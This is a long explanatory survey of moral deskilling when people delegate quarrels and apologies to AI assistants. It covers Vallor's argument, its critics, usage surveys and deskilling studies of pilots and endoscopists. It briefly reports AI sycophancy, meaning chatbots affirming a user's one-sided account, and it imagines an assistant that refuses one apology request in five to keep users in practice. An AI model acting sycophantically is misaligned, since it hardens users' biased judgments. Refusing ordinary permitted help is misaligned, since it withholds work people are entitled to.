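# Moral and Interpersonal Deskilling When Judgment Is Delegated to AI Assistants

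## What is handed over, and what losing a moral skill would mean

Moral deskilling means that people lose a practised ability to treat others well because a machine or another person now does the work that kept the ability in use. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised this worry about automation in general. It now applies to everyday life, because people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude who was right in a quarrel, what they owe someone and how to apologise. Moral skill here means the practised ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge it and act well. It differs from knowing moral rules, since a person can know that confidences should be kept and still not notice that they have just broken one.

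Suppose a man mentions in passing at a family dinner that his sister has lost her job, which she told him in confidence two weeks earlier. Their parents start offering her money. She says little for the rest of the meal, leaves early, and does not answer his message the next day. He thinks she is overreacting, and he remembers that she once let slip a secret of his. That evening he types his version of the dinner into a chatbot and asks it to decide who was in the wrong and write the apology.

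Doing this without help would take five abilities. He has to notice the harm, which means recognizing that her silence had to do with him and that the news was hers to tell. He has to imagine how the dinner felt to her, with her parents discussing her rent in front of everyone. He has to judge what he owes her, including whether an apology is enough or he should also speak to their parents, and whether her old indiscretion matters. He has to find words that name what he did instead of regretting that she "felt hurt". And he has to face her reaction. She may cry, say it's fine in a tone that shows it isn't, or bring up something from ten years ago, and he will have a second or two to respond.

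Different requests hand over different parts of this. The table shows who does the work in each case.

| What he asks | Noticing the harm | Taking her perspective | Judging what is owed | Finding the words | Facing her reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why has she gone quiet?" | both | assistant | brother | brother | brother |
| "Who was in the wrong?" | brother | assistant | assistant | brother | brother |
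| "I broke her confidence. Write the apology." | brother | both | brother | assistant | brother |
| "Who was in the wrong? Then write the apology." | brother | assistant | assistant | assistant | brother |
| "Here is her reply. What do I send back?" | assistant | assistant | assistant | assistant | assistant |
| "Here is my draft. What have I missed?" | both | both | both | brother | brother |

Noticing is the hardest of the five to delegate. The assistant works from the account he types, so if he leaves out that she told him in confidence, its judgment won't take that into account. A good assistant might ask about it, but he would not have consulted it about a harm he hadn't partly noticed himself. He still has to face her reaction if he visits or calls her. If the quarrel moves to text messages, he can delegate that too, and only has to copy and paste each reply.

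### How many people ask

The figures depend heavily on how pollsters word the question. The polling firm Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. "Advice" could cover a choice of college course as well as a quarrel. A British poll of 2,000 adults for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, covered personal guidance more specifically. *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, published by Christian Daily International, reports that 21% of adults use chatbots for this purpose, as do 42% of Generation Z adults. Of those who do, 54% found chatbots more helpful than their family and friends.

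The closest match to the example of the brother comes from a May 2026 survey at Elon University in the United States, reported in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). In the survey, 27% of adult internet users had used AI for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months, a category that includes amusing themselves. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, which is about one in seven of all adult internet users. One respondent described telling the chatbot about a relationship and then asking "how to fix it and what did I do wrong?"

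Narrower questions give lower numbers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and about half did not use chatbots at all. The share is smaller still when conversations are counted instead of people. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept roughly 639,000 after filtering for unique users. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that about 6% of these sought personal advice and 12% of that group concerned relationships, which is less than 1% of all the conversations. The surveys and the logs are compatible because someone who asks about spreadsheets every day and about a sister twice a year would report both uses in a survey, but a conversation sampled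 from that person's logs would nearly always be about spreadsheets.

### Five terms

Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental effort a task requires. The brother offloads every time he asks, and nothing bad follows from that alone.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability because a machine or another person now does the work that kept it in use. The brother would be deskilled if he could apologise decently at thirty but no longer could after ten years of consulting a chatbot. Suppose he has a fifteen-year-old daughter who has been able to consult an assistant since her first falling-out with a friend. She has little of that skill to lose, so her risk is never-skilling, which some authors call "no-skilling". This is the failure to acquire an ability because something took over the occasions for learning it. Many of Gallup's respondents are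 closer to her position than to his.

Automation complacency is a failure of supervision in which people check a usually reliable automatic system too little and miss its errors. After nine sensible answers, the brother sends the tenth without reading it properly, and misses a mistake he may have been quite capable of spotting.

Scaffolding is help that supports a learner's own effort and is withdrawn as the learner's ability grows. The last request in the table, where he writes a draft and then asks what he missed, could work as scaffolding, but only if he needs to ask less over time. If he is still submitting every draft ten years later, he is offloading the checking.

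### Worse advice, less effort, lost ability

Three separate things can go wrong for the brother, and arguments about AI advice often treat them as one.

He may judge worse on this one occasion than he would have alone. The assistant has heard only his side, and AI systems are prone to sycophancy, affirming users' views, actions or self-image more than the situation warrants. In the Elon survey, 35% of those who use AI for personal purposes reported that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. A commentary, McMaster University's *Why people are turning to AI first for relationship advice*, warns that reassurance can harden a one-sided reading of a quarrel far too quickly. Experimenters have since tested how strong this effect is by having people discuss real quarrels with agreeable chatbots. If the assistant hardens his reading in this way, he sends a grudging apology and his sister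 stays angry. That harm is real, but bad advice can cause it without damaging his judgment, so it leaves open how well he could handle a quarrel by himself next year.

He may also stop making the effort. Some people seem to notice this in themselves. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, surveyed US adults who use chatbots and found that 51% felt they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time, while 39% said they were growing overly dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. These are people's impressions of their own habits across every kind of task. They don't show whether a man could still write the apology if his phone died, and neither does his behavior while the phone works.

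The third possibility is a lasting loss of ability, and only this counts as deskilling or, in his daughter's case, never-skilling. Without the assistant, he would do worse than if he had never used one, even with every reason to try.

Good advice protects him only against the first of these. An assistant that judged every family quarrel better than he does would spare him some bad apologies, but it would also remove any reason to work a quarrel out for himself. The lasting loss could therefore be greatest where the advice is best. A flattering assistant might instead spoil one apology and leave him to learn something when his sister tells him what she thinks of it. Heavy use also may not end in loss, because a person who reads forty decent apologies may learn how they work. Any serious study has to allow for the possibility that people improve.

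### What evidence of a loss would need

The first requirement is an unaided test, which compares how people perform after the assistant is taken away with how people who never had it perform. If the brother's apologies improve once a chatbot writes them, the chatbot may account for all of the improvement. Researchers are tempted to skip the test because the assisted work is already available and easy to score.

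The comparison group matters most for the young. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the daughter's class averages 40 out of 100 on a test of handling quarrels. Half the class then has an assistant for a year. When everyone is retested without assistants, that half averages 50 and the other half 60. A before-and-after comparison would show that the assisted half gained ten points, but not that they ended ten points behind their classmates. Never-skilling can't be detected without a second group because it can happen without any pupil's score falling.

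Researchers should also assign the assistant at random, since people who seek out chatbots differ from those who don't. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans across two studies how often they seek moral advice, and from whom. Those who consulted other non-religious sources more often also consulted chatbots more often, a strong link with standardised coefficients of 0.60 and 0.41 after controlling for the other factors in the researchers' models. This counts somewhat against the idea that people are replacing their friends with chatbots, since those who ask most often seem to ask both. It also makes simple comparisons of users with non-users hard to interpret, because frequent askers may have been less sure of their own judgment from the start, or more conscientious. Similarly, young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend reported more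 loneliness, but, as Gault noted, the researchers could not tell which came first.

The test also has to come after a delay. A test given minutes after the assistant is removed may pick up temporary effects, such as tiredness, annoyance at losing the help, or fresh memory of the last piece of advice. Loss through disuse, if it happens, should build up over months without practice, so a single laboratory session could miss it. The best design would have a long period of use, then a gap, then the test.

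Last, the test has to measure moral or social skill, and this is probably the hardest condition to meet. Arithmetic has an answer key. "Who was in the wrong at dinner?" often does not, and a test that scored people by their agreement with a panel would partly measure conformity. The five abilities help here because they call for different tests, some of which need no ruling on the quarrel itself:

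- For noticing, researchers can count how many of the morally relevant details in a story a person picks up without prompting.
- For perspective-taking, they can compare a person's guess about what someone felt with that someone's own account.
- For wording, the person who receives an apology can rate it without knowing how it came about.
- For facing a reaction, an actor can play the sister and leave the script.

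The ability to judge what is owed is still hard to measure. Researchers could score the reasons people give and the considerations they overlook, but somebody has to decide which considerations matter. A good result on one ability also would not show that the others are intact. The brother might keep his judgment through years of chatbot use and still lose his composure when his sister starts to cry.

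### If the assistant is always there

Even if a study met all these conditions and found a loss, a sceptic could still ask why it matters. Hardly anybody can extract a square root by hand any more, and this causes few problems. On this view, if a good assistant is always within reach, losing the ability to word an apology harms the brother about as much as forgetting how to do long division.

This reply is fairly strong for work that people do alone, at a keyboard and in their own time. But it assumes that the assistant is good as well as available, and checking whether it is good takes some of the skill in question. A person can check one calculator against another. He can also ask a second chatbot about a quarrel, but its answer will rest on the same one-sided account he gave the first.

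The reply is weakest when his sister is standing in front of him. He has no time to type, and looking down at his phone while she is talking would hurt her again. He must also first see from her face that something is wrong, or it will not occur to him to ask anyone. And most people still want such conversations with each other, even if they use AI for personal purposes. In the Elon survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 59% of Americans who use AI this way would rather talk with friends or family, 11% would rather talk with AI, and 27% value both about equally.

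Better devices could close part of the gap. An earpiece that listened in and told him what to say would solve the timing problem, and one with a camera might even detect her expression before he did. But his sister would then be responding to the device's words instead of his, and if she found out, he would owe her an apology for that too.

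## Shannon Vallor's argument that automation weakens moral skill

Vallor first made her argument about soldiers. By 2013 armed drones, sentry robots and missile-defence systems were doing a growing share of the work of war, and most of the ethical debate was about whether machines could obey the laws of war. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) asked what would happen to the people who stopped making the decisions. She granted, for the sake of argument, that the machines might judge better than the best-trained soldiers. She worried that soldiers who no longer had to decide when force is justified would lose that skill or never develop it. In 2015 she extended the argument to social media and care robots. Her reasoning is general enough to cover asking a chatbot to word an apology, though she was writing years before anyone could do that.

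### Four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Virtue needs practical wisdom. A person who wants to do right also has to see what a particular situation calls for.
2. Practical wisdom needs moral skill, and people acquire moral skill by practising it.
3. Practice needs occasions, meaning real situations in which a person has to judge and act, and can learn from what follows.
4. Automation removes occasions, because the machine now does the judging.

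If all four hold, automation leaves people with less moral skill than they would otherwise have had. Vallor presents this as a risk and does not predict that it will happen. She writes that whether a given technology deskills its users is "an empirical question" that depends on how people use it.

The first three premises come from Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building. Vallor's example is honesty. A child starts by copying someone honest. With repetition, she comes to see for herself why honesty is good, and she learns whom to tell the truth, when, how, and how much of it. The brother at the family dinner told the truth to the wrong people at the wrong time, and the rule "be honest" would not have stopped him.

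On this account, virtue requires both moral skill and the right motive. A man may know exactly how to apologise to his brother but do it only to stay in his mother's will. If he sincerely wants to make amends but has no idea how, he will probably make things worse.

Premise 4 draws most on Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which described what happened to skilled workers as managers reorganised and automated production. Vallor uses this literature's example of machinists whose skills lost their value once factories installed automated machine tools. Sociologists mostly studied the effect on workers' pay and independence, but Vallor cares more about the skills, which she thinks people may have reason to miss even if the products are just as good. She also admits that the history since Braverman is mixed. Computers relieved many office workers of filing and copying and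 gave them harder, more interesting work. Similar fears have also been wrong before, such as the fear some people had in the 1920s that the telephone would ruin the capacity for moral interaction.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, points out that Braverman was mainly writing about power. In Braverman's account, knowledge passes from craftsmen to managers and engineers, and the total may even grow while the workers lose control over how they work. If the same happened with quarrels, the companies that train the assistants would increasingly hold the knowledge of how to apologise, and a software update could change how millions of people say sorry. The comparison is limited because nobody prevents the brother from writing his own apology, whereas factory owners took the work away from machinists, who had no lathes at home.

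### Weapons, social media and care robots

Vallor's most detailed example is the soldier who supervises an autonomous weapon. Armies often promise to keep a human "on the loop", meaning a person can veto what the machine proposes. She doubts this preserves much skill. Some systems give the operator a fraction of a second to object, and planners expect one operator to watch dozens or even hundreds of machines. People also tend to trust a computer's judgment over their own.

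Vallor also objects that, even with plenty of time, an operator needs experience to overrule a decision well. A person must have made many decisions of that kind, got some of them wrong and been corrected by someone better. If machines make all the decisions, the next supervisors will have had no such training. The brother can also veto the assistant's draft, since he can read it before he sends it. His veto is worth something because he spent years writing his own apologies, but his daughter's might be worth much less without that practice.

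According to Ess (2025), Vallor argued in 2010 that the design of social media threatened patience, perseverance and empathy, which people need for face-to-face conversation, long relationships and raising children. This could happen when someone tires of hearing about a friend's divorce online and drifts away from the conversation without the friend noticing, and so gets less practice at listening patiently and attentively.

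Researchers have measured a related ability, resisting distraction. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) reports that people who often use several media at once are more distractible, although the link with everyday lapses of attention is small. This is weak support for Vallor, because someone who is easily distracted from a film may still notice when a family member is upset.

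Care robots raise a different problem, because people learn moral skills by caring for others. Someone who nurses an ailing father learns to tell pain from bad temper, and to stay gentle when he is rude. If a robot does the nursing, they lose that chance to learn. But robots could also give people more time for care. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, an undated research plan from Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University, suggests that robots that shop and cook could let people be more involved parents. That would depend on how parents used the time saved.

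Vallor agrees that technology can raise moral skill as well as lower it. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* quotes her as saying that it is "absolutely incoherent" to be human and anti-technology. She advises armies to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely bad. Elsewhere, she proposes systems that leave the decision to soldiers but point out morally relevant features of the battlefield, or show them how their past decisions compare with norms of honour, courage and restraint. The closest equivalent for the brother is asking an assistant what his own draft has missed. Vallor has less faith in simulators, because she doubts that a simulation carries the moral weight of the real thing. The same doubt applies to chatbots that play an angry friend so that people can rehearse.

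### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 is close to a definition for followers of Aristotle, and most other people can accept some version of it. A reader who dislikes the word "virtue" can substitute "treating people well" without affecting the argument. But people who think that treating others well is entirely a matter of results would reject the premise, because on their view an unskilled person with an excellent adviser can still treat others well.

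Premise 2 is more doubtful. Humanising Machine Intelligence raises the possibility that people can acquire moral judgment purely intellectually. Its researchers expect to answer that judgment requires sensitivity to what matters morally, which people are unlikely to have without relevant experience. Their answer seems right for some of the brother's five abilities and doubtful for others. A thoughtful hermit might work out from books what a man owes a sister whose confidence he has broken, but he would be much less likely to notice her silence at the table or to cope when she cried.

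The theory is also weakest on noticing. *Shannon Vallor's Technomoral Virtues*, a summary of her later work, reports that Vallor herself thinks classical virtue ethics doesn't adequately explain how people develop this kind of attention. Without such an explanation, it's hard to know whether a chatbot takes away the practice that develops it.

These premises also don't fully support the word "deskilling", because Aristotle was mainly explaining how people *acquire* virtue, not how they lose it. In the passage Vallor quotes, he says a virtuous act must come from "a firm and unchangeable character". If the brother had such a character at forty, ten years of chatbot use should not undo it. Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics* gives Vallor some support. There Aristotle says that virtuous activities are even more lasting than scientific knowledge, and suggests that this is because good people engage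 in them continually. Someone who stopped might therefore lose their virtue. But this is a brief remark, and the argument remains stronger for people who are still forming their habits.

Ess focuses on those people. He expects AI to cause deskilling first, as adults let it make judgments for them, and then no-skilling. He compares students who have ChatGPT write their essays to Kierkegaard's schoolboys, who copy the answers from the back of the book and think they have cheated the teacher.

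Parts of his case are much weaker than this comparison, though the worry about the fifteen-year-old daughter doesn't depend on them. His bleakest forecast depends on a "techno-monarchy" that no longer educates the public for independent judgment, which is a much larger assumption than teenagers using chatbots. He also says it is painfully clear that social abilities have already declined, but cites no measurements.

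### Hovd's objection

Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, disputes the step from needing practice to needing particular occasions for it. He thinks Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that only war can teach. If a soldier's courage is instead ordinary courage applied in war, a reasonably decent recruit arrives with most of what she needs and has to learn only how to read a new situation. Taking her off the battlefield would then not leave her unable to tell right from wrong.

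He rejects the idea of a separate kind for two reasons. The average soldier sees too little combat for it to form their character. And if only combat taught people to judge the conduct of war, elected civilians would not be qualified to oversee an army.

Hovd's main example, which Vallor also uses, is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot at the My Lai massacre. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My. Thompson, who had been sent to support the operation, saw what was happening and landed his aircraft between the advancing troops and the fleeing villagers. Hovd asks where Thompson learned to do that. According to his biography, his family in Georgia valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them, and as a boy he was active in the Scouts and the Episcopal Church. He may have learned little of this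 from war.

This is a good objection to the strong claim that Hovd attributes to Vallor, but she may need only the weaker claim that general decency has to be practised in a new setting before it works well there. Hovd accepts that soldiers may need new practical skills and an awareness of what is going on around them. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how well moral skill transfers between settings, which neither of them tests.

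Hovd can worry less about soldiers losing moral skill because people get their moral education at home, at church and among friends. But people now consult AI assistants about each other in those same settings. If Thompson's courage came from that education, a technology that took over settling family quarrels might do more damage than one that took over targeting.

But transfer would also protect the brother, because each time he calms a colleague or comforts his daughter, he gets some practice for the next quarrel with his sister. He would have to delegate a great deal before he ran short of practice. The tiny share of Claude conversations about relationships suggests that few people delegate that much.

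Even if people delegate few quarrels, the loss could be real if those are the ones that would teach them most. Humanising Machine Intelligence cites a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation", in which the machine handles the easy cases and the operator must take over the hard ones without the practice that the easy ones used to give. People with chatbots may well do the opposite, settling small frictions themselves and handing over the quarrels that baffle them. They would then keep the basic skills but stop improving. Nobody has counted how many occasions people hand over, or which ones, so for quarrels, premise 4 is a guess about quantity.

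Hovd accepts that deskilling can happen, but he thinks it more likely comes from changes in the institutions around people. He gives the example of American college basketball, which banned the dunk from 1967 to 1976. Players who relied on dunking became less effective overnight, though their bodies and training had not changed. Hovd argues that drones did something similar to armies. Air strikes now required less money and manpower and carried less political risk, so governments could carry out many more of them. Strikes that each looked acceptable could together become a reign of terror for the civilians living underneath, and possibly nobody in the chain of command would notice. He therefore expects the loss of skill to show among military leaders before it shows among drone operators.

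On this view, moral know-how can move from individuals to rules and machines largely without a problem, provided that the institution as a whole still has it. That may be true of an army or a hospital, but a family has no procedures manual, and no one else can stay calm on the brother's behalf when his sister turns up at the door. Hovd's point about changed surroundings does apply to families. If anybody can produce a graceful apology in ten seconds, graceful apologies may stop counting for much. A man who was good at finding the right words would then be worse at making peace, even though he had not lost that skill.

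### Eisikovits and Feldman, and Yang's reply

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman moved the argument from war to ordinary work. They ask whether anything would be left to worry about if AI made fairer decisions than people do. As Yang (2026) reconstructs it in *Against Moral Deference*, their answer rests on Aristotle's claim that reasoning well is the distinctive function of human beings. Repeated use of reason builds the virtues, and exercising them is part of a good life. A personnel manager whose software now chooses whom to hire has therefore lost part of a good life, even if every choice is fairer than before.

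This argument goes further than Vallor's four premises, because the manager loses something at once, before any skill has faded. It also depends on Aristotle's disputed claim that human beings have a function, and it isn't obvious that someone who hated hiring people is worse off when she no longer has to do it. The manager could also use her judgment with her children and friends instead, though that reply is weaker now that people use such software outside work too.

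Yang, an undergraduate at Vanderbilt University, accepts much of the Aristotelian picture but rejects the pessimism. He imagines "artificial moral agents", systems that choose their own ethical standards and act on them in new situations without human intervention, and asks whether such a system could be responsible for what it did. For Aristotle, a responsible agent must control the action and know what it is doing. Yang thinks an advanced system could have control, because it could weigh alternatives and revise its plans. He thinks it would lack the knowledge, because seeing what matters morally depends partly on feelings such as fear, shame and pity, and a system without conscious experience has none. He adds that no one could hold it to account in a way that satisfied a victim, and compares punishing it to kicking a rock that has rolled downhill and hurt someone.

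Since the machine can't be responsible, Yang concludes that the human user remains so and has a strong reason to keep thinking. He borrows a distinction from the philosophers Tsai and Ku between heeding an adviser, which means considering its opinion carefully but still deciding for oneself, and deferring, which means replacing one's own judgment with the adviser's. (The philosophical literature on moral deference also bears on the experiments with chatbot advice.) A user who heeds the machine can learn from every disagreement, because she improves her reasoning when it is right and practises finding the mistake when it is wrong.

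He also argues that errors compound over several steps. A system that is right 95% of the time on each step of a moral problem gets all five steps right only about 77% of the time, and all ten steps of a longer problem slightly less than 60% of the time. He concludes that people should keep authority over serious decisions. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. It also leaves out human error. A person who is right 90% of the time on each step would get all ten right only about 35% of the time, so the same arithmetic could favour the machine.

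The main difficulty is that people who are responsible for a decision have a reason to check it but may not do so. Yang discusses this as the "easy chair problem", a term from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. A tired man knows that a walk would refresh him but stays in front of the television with a beer. Yang replies that people will make the effort because moral decisions often have high stakes. That may be true of a hospital committee, but the stakes of one apology to a sister usually look modest, and a habit of skimming drafts could form over many such apologies. Yang accepts that practice is essential for children and says that adults should keep them from relying too much on such systems. He leaves this to education and regulation, but concedes that supervision may be difficult.

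### Turning freed attention to judgment

Yang also argues that machines could take over tedious work and leave people more attention for moral questions. This argument does not depend on disagreement. In his example, a hospital committee has to allocate organs. The system compiles medical data, catches inconsistent records and estimates survival, which gives the committee more time to discuss how to weigh the length of a life against its quality.

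Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, develop a related idea for military commanders. They describe judgment as a finite resource that fatigue and stress run down. A commander may have enough judgment to handle one threat but start making mistakes if a second front opens. It can then be wise to let a machine intercept incoming missiles so that she can concentrate on everything else.

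Their strict rule for delegation is to avoid opaque systems by default. They picture a commander's judgment as a meter that falls from 100 to 0, and say she should delegate only if she expects to run out otherwise. If she delegates and ends the day with plenty left, she delegated too early and should reflect on why. They argue for this picture by example and offer no measurements of how judgment drains or recovers.

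By their standard, the brother should rarely delegate. He may well be exhausted at eleven at night, but unlike the commander he can go to bed and write to his sister in the morning. Wood and Rebera remark that a nap is sometimes the right operational decision.

They also concede that if a machine always takes over the same task first, because handing it over saves the most effort, the commander may lose that skill. They know of no sure remedy, but they hope that self-reflection will help and that people will gain in character and judgment what they lose in technical skill. That trade makes sense for a commander who forgets how to plot an interception, but less so when the delegated task is itself a moral judgment.

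The same problem limits the organ example. A hospital committee can hand over the clerical work that makes up much of its preparation without giving up any moral thinking, but an apology involves little clerical work. The brother may realise only while searching for words that his sister had to sit through a discussion of her rent. If the assistant finds the words for him, his attention is free, but there may be nothing left for him to think about.

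Vallor is sceptical in general about how people will use the attention that automation frees. In the past, automation eventually opened new fields for human expertise, but in a later essay, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she warns that technical, political and economic conditions may break this pattern.

### Whether the skill matters in itself

If moral skill is valuable only for its results, the harm from assistants weakening it would depend on how much worse people then treated each other. Humanising Machine Intelligence gives two reasons to expect worse treatment. First, automated systems fail, and someone then has to step in. Second, moral norms change, but AI systems learn from past data and tend to reproduce past values, so someone has to notice when those values are out of date.

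The second reason would still apply even if the assistant were perfectly reliable, but it requires only that enough people keep the skill. The same research plan suggests that automated systems could hand a random sample of decisions back to humans to keep them in practice. An assistant built this way might refuse to write one apology in five and tell the brother to write it himself, but he would probably use a different chatbot instead.

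Vallor thinks that moral skill is also valuable in itself. She argues that people regret the decline of handicraft even when factories make equally good things, and that moral skill is far more valuable than any craft. A world of excellent machines and morally unskilled people would be worse, even if the lack of skill harmed nobody. The comparison with handicraft may prove less than she wants, because something can have value in itself and still not be worth much inconvenience. Most people who regret the decline of hand weaving, for example, still buy factory shirts.

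Practising moral skills can also be bad for other people. If the brother practises on his sister, she gets a worse apology, and she didn't agree to that. One reply, which Humanising Machine Intelligence traces to Kant, is that respecting people may partly consist in thinking through decisions that seriously affect them. His own effort would then be part of what he owes her. But on this view he wrongs her by delegating even once, whether or not his skills decline, so the reply is an objection to delegation and has little to do with deskilling.

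Both views require evidence about whether any skill is lost, but they differ on which losses matter. Someone who cares only about results needs to know whether people do worse in situations they still have to face alone, such as comforting a sister in tears, and can ignore a decline in anything the assistant will always do for them. But every lasting loss matters to someone who values the skill itself, even the loss of abilities that the assistant exercises better.

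### Mostly arguments, few measurements

The Australian researchers thought the technology too new and too powerful to wait for a long-term study, so they proposed laboratory experiments. In one, participants would make the moral decisions in an activity themselves, or have a machine make some or all of them, and then get a chance to cheat. This would show whether delegation makes people more willing to cheat soon afterward, but not whether they had lost a moral skill. The plan includes no results.

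In the broadest review of the published work, Žnidarič and colleagues gathered 937 papers on the harms of digital technology to human thinking, 584 of them empirical. On moral and ethical deskilling, they found mostly conceptual and narrative work, starting with Vallor's two papers, and a few systematic reviews. The one empirical study they single out, a classroom quasi-experiment, found a modest effect that they consider consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflective work.

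The reviewers looked only for negative effects, so they had reason to include any measured loss of moral skill they found. They did not grade the quality of the studies, and their keyword searches ended in August 2025, so they will have missed more recent experiments. Only 21 of the empirical papers dealt with AI. These relied heavily on self-reports and almost exclusively studied adults and university students rather than children, whose habits are still forming.

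## What happened to pilots, endoscopists and maths solvers when the help was withdrawn

Hardly anyone has measured moral skill before and after automation, but researchers have measured other skills. They have watched airline pilots fly without their computers, counted the growths that doctors find in the bowel without AI, and taken a chatbot away from people halfway through a set of fraction problems. Only some of these people did worse than expected.

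### Why people stop checking

In most automated jobs, people still get some practice by checking the machine's work. For instance, when a flight computer calculates where to begin the descent, the crew is supposed to make its own rough calculation and compare the two. People lose this practice too when they trust the automation too much to check it, which is known as automation complacency.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency. They found that both experts and beginners become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who has checked a system a hundred times and found nothing wrong has good reason to look instead at the tasks that will fail without her. Her checks get shorter, and eventually she may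 look at a wrong reading without taking it in.

A complacent operator may still be able to do the job. But if checking was the only practice she had left, complacency could lead to deskilling over the years.

The loss of skill would matter most when something goes wrong, because the operator then has to take over the hardest cases, as Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. She also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

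The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner (2014) warned that pilots already had to take over suddenly with skills that had faded from disuse, and that drivers of self-driving cars would have to do the same with less time and fewer safeguards.

### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, in a simulator for about five hours each. The pilots flew into Memphis, an airport most of them didn't know, with a copilot who carried out instructions but was told not to point out problems. The researchers tested two kinds of skill separately.

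To test their hand skills, the pilots flew first with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that showed them how to steer), and then by hand without it. Only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised flying by hand without the flight director, but the group still coped well. On arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on, 23% with the flight director and 15% without it, and these differences were not statistically significant.

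The only clear difference favored less automation. When the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of their speed assignments with the flight director on and 6% with it off. Casner and colleagues had already suspected, from the errors on arrival, that pilots struggled with the automatic throttle when they used it without the autopilot. Partial help may therefore be harder to work with than none.

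To test thinking skills, the researchers had the pilots navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which all of them had learned in training but none had practised recently. All but one could still tune a beacon and set a course. But they missed five of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet, whereas their altitude errors when flying by hand on arrival had averaged less than 1,000 feet. The researchers also secretly switched off the warning system and made instruments fail to test whether the pilots would notice. Overall, the pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble keeping track of their position, deciding what came next and recognizing failures than they did handling the aircraft.

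An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, and about 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Mind-wandering was not measurably related to their hand-flying errors, but it was associated with worse performance on the thinking tasks. This fits the idea that attentive supervision maintains those skills. Another possible explanation is that less able pilots both lose focus more and navigate worse.

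Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had always flown without computers, so their results can't show how much skill anyone had lost. A 1971 experiment they describe fills part of this gap. Researchers trained people to fly on instruments, stopped all their flying for four months and then retested them. Hand skills held up surprisingly well, but the ability to recall procedures and keep track of the aircraft had deteriorated significantly. Flying regulations reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone in clear weather, but may not fly on instruments after six months off.

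### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by drawing a box around anything on the screen that looks suspicious.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors got used to the system, and compared unaided examinations from roughly three months before the AI was introduced and three months after. The 19 doctors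 had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, not significantly different from the earlier unaided rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any decline in detection seems to have been mainly in less advanced growths.

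This was an unaided test on real patients, but it can't show what caused the drop. Every centre got the AI, so no group of doctors worked through the same months without it. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed in ways the researchers hadn't recorded. In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. The drop may have come from a heavier workload. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether anyone had hurried.

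Chance may also have contributed. At the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by about 12 points, and it fell least at the two centres with the lowest rates. The researchers suggest that weaker centres had less skill to lose, but they acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have been making less effort rather than losing an ability. They were still using the AI on other days, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on it made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it was off. Their effort might return if the AI were removed permanently. The paper also cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on, as if they were waiting for its box to appear.

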